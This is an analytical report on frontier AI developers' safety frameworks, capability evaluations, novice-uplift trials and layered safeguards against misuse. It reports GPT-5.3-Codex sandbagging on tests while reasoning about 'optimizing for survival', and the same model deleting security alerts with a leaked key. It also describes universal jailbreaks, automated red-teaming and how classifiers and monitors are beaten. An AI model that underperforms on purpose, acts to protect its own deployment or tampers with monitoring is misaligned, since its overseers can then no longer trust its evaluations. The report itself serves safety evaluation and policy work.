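In 2025 OpenAI had no standard for models at the Critical level, but it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. When OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the company's doubts about Astra on 7 August, version 2 of the framework still had no Critical standard, only an instruction to halt until one existed. Eleven days later, Constantin reports, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It had paused some training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the model was the company's first at the Critical level, after OpenAI had delayed parts of its development to strengthen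 safeguards. A threshold with no written standard can therefore still slow a company down, but the company must then write the standard while a valuable model is on hold.

### A list, an outcome or an argument

In the "then" part of an if-then commitment, a developer can promise specific controls, an outcome or an argument. To address theft of model weights, for example, it could promise background checks for staff with access, isolated environments for untrusted inputs, and a security team on call day and night. It could instead promise that a well-resourced criminal group will be unable to steal the weights, or promise to show, with evidence, that theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

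Most frameworks combine concrete measures, outcomes and arguments in their safeguard requirements. For security, Google adopts the goals of RAND's security levels as the outcomes to achieve and treats the concrete measures as examples that may change. It also requires an argument, called a safety case, for any model at a Critical Capability Level.

In less than three years, Anthropic has moved from writing safeguard requirements as lists of controls to specifying outcomes, and then to relying on arguments for safety. Its 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels and listed the controls each required. Some of its testing rules were equally specific, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold.

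In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its list of ASL-3 controls with standards for safeguards to meet. Safeguards on a generally available model had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. For internal use and trusted customers, access controls and monitoring together were enough. Anthropic also loosened its testing rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. It replaced tests specified in advance, which might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

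The February 2026 rewrite extended this approach to safeguards. Anthropic had found that specifying controls for future capabilities was "overly rigid". The policy now sets out which claim a developer should defend and which attackers it should consider, and leaves the choice of controls to the developer. It also summarizes Anthropic's own plans beside each recommendation to the industry.

### What gets stricter between Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

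Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Its threshold for new weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. The recommended safeguards become stricter mainly because the assumed attacker is stronger.

For known weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Jailbreaks should be hard to use reliably for long, and security should stop opportunistic theft. For new weapons, the developer has to argue that even well-funded, well-staffed groups are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Anthropic says the exact level of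 security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by credible rules of their own.

At both thresholds, Anthropic requires that attackers not become "significantly" more likely to succeed, but it doesn't put a number on the word. The wording is no stricter at the second threshold, even though Anthropic reserves that threshold for weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. If "significantly" means the same increase in probability in both cases, a developer could accept more expected harm from new weapons than from known ones, and a written risk threshold would make this visible.

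For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or use stronger ones. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendation to the industry. For new weapons, it states no such expectation and promises wider ASL-3 coverage, which may fall well short of stopping the attackers it describes.

### Which form holds a developer to its word

Lists of required safeguards are the easiest to check. An auditor can find out whether staff have had background checks and whether a classifier is running. But a company can complete every item and still be exposed to risks the drafters didn't think of. Anthropic had classifiers in place for nearly a year while its contractors' traffic went unfiltered. Lists also become outdated quickly, and Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests that an exact rule can take effort away from better work.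 That evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted to loosen the rule, but its explanation is plausible.

A promise to achieve an outcome stays useful longer than a promise to use particular methods, because the developer can change its methods. It also addresses the public's main concern, whether the safeguards work. Outsiders can check it only if it comes with a measurement and a pass mark, and the wording "sufficiently minimize" gives neither. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards mostly omit any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI tells its staff to choose a measure and an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. But staff choose these case by case, so outsiders don't know the pass mark beforehand.

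An argument is the most flexible form. It can address a threat that no list anticipated, and it shows reasoning that a completed checklist would hide. It also leaves the most room for self-serving judgement, because the developer selects the evidence, writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, the company's own executives decide whether an argument is strong enough.

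Someone drafting a policy might reasonably use more than one form, and Anthropic's policy keeps some of the older ones. Its plan for known weapons lists classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security measures. Anthropic also promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to resist jailbreaks. This is one of the easier promises in the policy to check, since testers could attack the old and new filters and compare the results. For new weapons, no one knows yet which controls will be enough, so it is harder to avoid relying on an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and independent judgement of that argument matters more.

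### Risk Reports

Anthropic makes its arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

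In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how it chose its threat models, describe them, give the test results for each model, and discuss how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the risk that remains from each threat, states whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and discusses whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to the industry. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it considers a model's absolute risk significant, it has to say so, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

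These requirements let readers compare Anthropic's conduct with its recommendations, which is useful because the two differ for new weapons. Each report must also discuss notable changes from the safeguards described in the previous one. Anthropic can weaken a safeguard between reports, but it is supposed to disclose the change and, if the change is lasting, try to ensure that it doesn't significantly raise the risk.

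Risk Reports don't coincide with releases, so Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to do so, starting only when it decides that the model poses such risks. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, also have 30 days to comment. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, so their criticism can arrive after executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

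Readers outside Anthropic see a redacted version. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and aims to briefly explain it. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can judge whether the public version is misleading, though they work for the company being assessed. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to leadership. The Safeguards Report matches each way severe harm could occur with the measures meant to prevent it. OpenAI publishes selected information from this process. Meta publishes a preparedness report with each major release. A report tied to a release is more timely for someone deciding whether to use that model, but Anthropic's format is better suited to risks that arise inside the company,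 which may not coincide with a release.

### How outside assessors grade the frameworks

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

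Nearly all the companies lacked a numerical risk tolerance, which Koessler and her co-authors want them to set first. SaferAI also found that companies generally failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development. METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting, but it counted any condition, however vague. The scores date from December 2025, so they apply to earlier versions of the Google, Meta and Anthropic frameworks.

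The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies from A to F. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Frameworks are only one of the six areas behind these grades, which also cover subjects such as current harms and information sharing. In its summer 2026 edition, the institute is more specific about frameworks and, like SaferAI, criticizes the lack of numerical thresholds.

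*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the April update to the framework an improvement because of its Tracked Capability Levels and stronger security standard. It criticises the new governance section as thin and finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

All these assessors grade mainly what companies have written or disclosed, so a company could earn a good mark for a framework it doesn't follow. Anthropic plans to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer will check whether Anthropic produced its risk assessments as promised, but will not judge whether the assessments' conclusions were right.

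## When test results are enough to require stronger safeguards

Even a precise threshold is of little use if tests can't show whether a model has reached it. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with new safeguards against its use for hacking. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but added the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

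A developer rules a capability out by showing that a model is below the threshold, and rules it in by showing that the model is above it. Neither can be shown with certainty. In practice, a developer has ruled a capability out when the chance that the model is above the threshold is small enough to release it without stronger safeguards. It has ruled the capability in when that chance is large enough to convince a sceptic who would have to pay for the safeguards. Much evidence falls between the two, such as tests that leave a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold.

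When tests neither show that a model has a dangerous capability nor rule it out, the required safeguards depend on the framework's default. The policy that Anthropic followed in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Under the opposite default, a developer would do nothing until someone showed that the model had the capability, which for biological weapons might require an actual attack.

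### What each kind of evidence can show

The cheapest tests are sets of questions, which address only one part of a threat model: whether the AI has knowledge that the attacker lacks. OpenAI ran four such sets in biology on GPT-5.3-Codex, and two of them show how much the result depends on the questions. Every model that OpenAI compared scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, but every model beat the median expert on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. Even a high score shows only that the AI has the knowledge, not that a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out the physical work.

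In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to complete many steps on its own. These tasks take more work to build than a quiz, but they are closer to the threat model because the AI carries out the attack itself. In OpenAI's practice networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. These results are weak evidence that the model could successfully attack a bank. OpenAI says its practice networks lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target, and have less of the clutter that accumulates in real networks.

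In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge its answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends it for testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas for biological threats, for which no answer key could exist. The findings depend on the judgement of a few people. They also suit some threat models better than others, because a virologist may get help that a novice would not know to ask for.

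Uplift trials measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people, 47 of them with technical backgrounds, worked on computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A trial like this can show that novices get useful help, but not that they could use that help at a laboratory bench. Trials also take months, and the developer has usually released a newer model by the time they finish.

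Real-world incidents are the only evidence about actual attackers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for risky biology research. Such cases show that people are trying and how they reach the model. They have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how far the scientists would have got without AI. A lack of incidents is only slightly reassuring, because developers count only what they detect and the first unmistakable incident could be a catastrophe.

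The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evaluations would.

### Why a model may be more capable than its score

Attackers can spend months finding better prompts and tools, so a developer needs to know the best a model can do. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, used the highest reasoning setting and made the model continue when it gave up. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier model had declined or deflected 30% of the questions in one biology set, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was.

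The scoring rule should also fit the threat model. For hacking puzzles, OpenAI gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds, to measure the model's peak skill. For attacks on web applications, it measures the success rate of single attempts, because repeated failures would help defenders notice an attacker.

Uplift trials can also underestimate how much a model could help, because participants may not elicit its full capabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift* found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices were not using all the help available, and more practised users might have done better.

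A safety buffer is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. The gap is needed because people may find ways to get more out of a model after the test, and the model may improve before the next one. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, but its later wording, "sufficiently far below", left the size to judgement. With a wider buffer, fewer dangerous models go without stronger safeguards, but more harmless models are given them unnecessarily.

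Tests also become less useful once they are saturated, meaning that most models score near the maximum. Evaluators can no longer use a saturated test to rule out a dangerous capability or to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on school-level and college-level hacking puzzles for this reason, and it has added tests with harder network attacks over several releases.

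A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Sandbagging weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability far more than evidence that it has one, because a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks.

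High scores can also be misleading. In one network exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish, then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model failed the exercise. Its first success was some evidence of resourcefulness, but not of the skill in evading detection that OpenAI had set out to measure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

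In early 2025, o3 matched top virologists on troubleshooting questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such help into laboratory work, as a note published by METR (2026) explains. The note's writer was one of the researchers on the largest published trial of that question, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, but the researchers registered their main outcome before the work began, and those who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

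The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants took a four-hour course on using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

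Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no procedures, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

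Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved it. The table gives the difference between the groups for every outcome. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: all three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
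| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval is consistent with no effect. Growing cells came closest to a clear result, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that is statistically significant on its own. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for how many they tested, so one such result could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

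Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers pooled all five in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Both analyses suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers added the pooled one after the planned analysis had proved weak.

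The main result has an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times, so it is far from proof that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For mid-2025 models, the result makes a very large effect unlikely, such as the fivefold uplift that forecasters had considered, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

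### What the result implies for later models

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. Better advice would help them little if they lacked manual skill, but a better model would remove part of the obstacle if the advice was wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect. In its example from the DNA task, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to models released since, although a novice with correct advice may still fail to complete the experiment.

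Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial also left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

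Newer models still seem to have gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, so people with more practice may get more out of the same software.

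Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, calls the result a "snapshot". By December 2026 that result can't rule out much about a new model, and without a new trial there is no comparable evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Two decisions made without proof

Anthropic faced the gap in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. The threshold it used then was the predecessor of its current one for known weapons, and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had judged that its previous model didn't need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Opus 4 then did clearly better than that previous model on some of the tasks Anthropic used as stand-ins for weapons work.

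Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them, though it had ruled out the need for the next, stricter level. It also wanted to test and refine the protections before it needed them, and it kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model did not require them.

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that after more than nine months of significant effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would visibly cross. He expects a long period in which a company can neither make a good case that risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic began to act as though its models could significantly help novices only in August 2026, fifteen months after the activation.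 The delay doesn't show that the activation was wrong, because that work hadn't ruled out the danger either.

OpenAI used a more explicit rule for its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. It assigned one test to each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold.

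Excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, so a model that fails any of them is below High, but one that passes all three may still be below it. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected its models to reach that level soon. GPT-5.2-Codex then fell short on the consistency test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although the consistency score rose only from 87% to 90%.

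Although GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, OpenAI still treated the model as High. In March, it applied similar safeguards to a general-purpose model, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes. With its later model Astra, the company went from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it.

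OpenAI's rule is easier to apply than Anthropic's, because it is easier to tell whether a model has failed to reach a pass mark than whether it is too close to a threshold. But a failed test rules out a capability only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face shows that OpenAI can still underestimate what its models can do.

### The argument for acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

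Both decisions rest on roughly the same reasoning:

1. A model past the threshold would make severe harm considerably more likely if it had no stronger safeguards.
2. The developer has tested the model seriously and can't show that it is below the threshold.
3. Better evidence will arrive only after many people have had access to the model.
4. Wrongly omitting the safeguards would cost much more than wrongly adding them.

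It follows that the developer should add the safeguards before release and relax them if later evidence clears the model.

One objection is that "can't rule out" is too easy a standard to meet. A sufficiently anxious tester can't rule out any dangerous capability, and a careless one may fail to rule one out because the tests were poor. OpenAI addresses this by requiring positive signs of danger. GPT-5.3-Codex had to pass three demanding tests before the company treated its own uncertainty as grounds for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's case for stronger safeguards was looser, but it also included a measured improvement over the previous model.

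A developer that releases a model and waits for more evidence before adding safeguards exposes the public to the risk in the meantime. It could delay the release instead, but that usually costs more than adding the safeguards. Waiting can help settle disagreements about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. But those results came out in February 2026, and the trial had tested models from the previous summer.

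False alarms are a more serious problem. Filters cost money to run and sometimes block honest researchers. False alarms can also damage credibility. Karnofsky argues that if one company slowed down while the evidence was still unclear, others would mostly see it as crying wolf, and later warnings might then persuade fewer people. If uncertainty carries a heavy penalty, a company also has a reason to judge that its model falls below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

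This is a good argument against pausing development whenever there is doubt, but it is much weaker against what Anthropic and OpenAI did. They released their models with added safeguards and said openly that they weren't sure the safeguards were necessary. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have little to retract, because they claimed only to be uncertain.

The promise to relax safeguards later deserves some doubt. Anthropic kept that option in 2025, but in its current policy it commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections against known weapons or replacing them with stronger ones. Newer models may well justify this commitment, but a developer deciding whether to adopt a precaution should probably expect its burden to last.

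### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can give novices significant help with a weapon. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is over the line. Its test flags 90% of models that are over the line, but also 40% of models that are below it. Among 100 such models, 10 would be over the line and the test would flag 9 of them. It would also flag 36 of the 90 harmless ones. The updated probabilities are:

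if the test flags the model: 9 / (9 + 36) = 20%

if it does not: 1 / (1 + 54) ≈ 2%

A positive result therefore doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, since four out of five flagged models are harmless. Whether to act depends on the costs. Suppose a model over the line would cause an expected loss of $1 billion without extra safeguards, and a model below it would cause none. The developer can wait, spend $2 million on account monitoring that prevents 20% of the loss, or spend $100 million on strong filters that prevent 80%. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the safeguard plus the probability that the model is over the line multiplied by the loss that remains.

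| Choice | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $200 million | $20 million |
| Monitoring | $162 million | $18 million |
| Strong filters | $140 million | $104 million |

At 20% the strong filters are the best choice, even though they will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. At 2% they would waste money, but the monitoring is still worth its price. In general, a safeguard is better than waiting when

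probability of danger > cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

That gives 100 / (1,000 × 0.8) = 12.5% for the strong filters and 2 / (1,000 × 0.2) = 1% for the monitoring. When both are available, the filters are the better choice above about 16%.

If poor elicitation or sandbagging caused the test to miss half of the dangerous models, a model that passed would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, not 2%.

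Whether the strong filters are worth building depends at least as much on the size of the loss, which no capability test measures. If the expected loss from a dangerous model were $500 million, the filters would be worth building only if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 25%, and a flagged model would not meet that threshold. If the expected loss were $10 billion, they would be worth building even for a model that had passed the test.

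## How to judge whether safeguards against misuse are strong enough

In that example, the strong filters prevented 80% of the expected loss by assumption. A real developer has to find out how much its safeguards prevent. Britain's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in several rounds before the models' release in July 2026. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a way past safeguards that works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

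### Turning a standard into a testable claim

OpenAI's wording sets no threshold, so no test could contradict it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific alternative. In its example, a hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards in place, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, T, which could be a number of deaths or dollars a year. The paper defines the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. Outsiders can dispute each of these figures, and testers can look for evidence that the claim is false.

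The claim is the main conclusion of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model could not help an attacker much even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability and argues that safeguards keep attackers from using it. A developer that can no longer rule out the ability needs a control case.

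The universal jailbreaks that most worry Anthropic are easier to test for. Testers try to get the system to answer a list of forbidden questions and count how many it answers well. To estimate harm from that count, someone still has to work out how much the answers would help a novice.

### What each layer costs an attacker

Refusals take the least effort to attack, because anyone can reword a request and try again immediately. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor's 95.8%. The share of harmless advanced biology questions it answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, which makes it more useful to honest biologists. That trade-off is reasonable only if other safeguards catch the harmful responses the model gives. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from its classifiers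 to make it less likely that one trick will defeat both.

With classifiers in place, an attacker needs a prompt that gets past both the model and the classifiers and still produces a useful answer. GPT-5.6's classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, then a slower reasoning model reads them and blocks high-risk responses. On test sets that OpenAI filled with difficult cases, the system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology content and 80.6% of dangerous cyber content.

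A filter that misses one dangerous request in five can still be useful, because OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker had to get ten requests past the filter and each had an independent 19.4% chance, all ten would succeed less than once in ten million tries. But the chances are far from independent, since wording that works once will often work again. A universal jailbreak can make all ten succeed, so developers care more about preventing such jailbreaks than about the average catch rate.

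Account-level detection looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic's 2024 plans described a model that is cheap to run, which scans finished conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. The stronger model can take longer because no user is waiting. OpenAI may respond to a risky account by monitoring it more closely, blocking more of its requests, cutting off advanced biology or cyber help, or banning it. A banned attacker loses time and needs a new account, which identity checks make harder to get.

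Bans come after the model has given some help, and they don't affect other models that the user runs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that one was a surveillance system whose operators also ran it on models hosted on their own premises, so closing their Claude account did not affect it.

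Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted people or organisations help that it blocks for everyone else. OpenAI runs one programme for life-sciences organisations, whose credentials and intended uses it reviews, and another for security professionals, who can also apply as individuals. Members are still monitored, and the most dangerous requests remain off limits. To get this access, an attacker would have to deceive the reviewers, work for a genuine member or steal a login. To guard against stolen logins, OpenAI requires individual members of the cyber programme to use stronger account security if they want its most capable models.

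Limited release keeps most potential attackers away from a model, but it depends on controlling every credential. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to The Next Web, this exposed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only through an outside tip.

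### Adding layers as models become more capable

OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. All three have refusal training, the two-stage classifiers and account enforcement.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal calculations while it writes. If a pattern in them suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. An attacker then has to disguise the model's calculations as well as its words, which is probably harder than disguising the words alone. Luna is also rated High but has no activation classifiers, so the rating alone doesn't determine which safeguards OpenAI uses.

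OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. To prepare for models at the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also wrote four scenarios involving new threats and built six test tasks from them. In early tests, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers used on those tasks.

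Anthropic controls access both by model and by request. It offers Claude Fable 5 to everyone, restricts its Mythos models, and has no plans to release a somewhat stronger model called Model 2. When a Fable 5 user asks about virology, toxicology or molecular design, the weaker Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research for now, and plans to offer trusted access to the model's full abilities.

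### Measuring how hard the safeguards are to beat

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years of computing on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The results of the best attack are more informative than the amount of searching. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the quality of its work. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further fixes.

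The zero applies only to that attack. Four private testing organisations worked on the safeguards for more than a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they found. The AI Security Institute still expects further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to its own. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' outputs as they worked. An outsider would probably need more than a few hours to find a jailbreak, but could also copy one that someone else had published.

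Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much harm they allow. A draft scale from Anthropic rates those for cyberattacks from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers obtain it?

Because of the first question, the score depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

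Many developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they report. A result Anthropic published in October 2026 makes a low number of successful attacks in a bounty less convincing as evidence of strong safeguards. The company compared an automated red-teaming system with the human entries to its biological-weapons bounties, which ran from 20 April to 11 September. Both faced the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

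Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and the result shows only that the machine was the better attacker, not how much forbidden information it extracted. Still, a developer that judged its safeguards by how long human participants took to break them would have overestimated their strength, at least against attackers with similar tools. Few novices have such tools today, and those who do would have to run them through accounts that the developer can ban, which would slow them down.

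### From red-team effort to residual risk

Clymer and colleagues estimate harm from the time testers spend beating safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team members try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unguarded model's answer). Testers don't actually lose their accounts during this exercise, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

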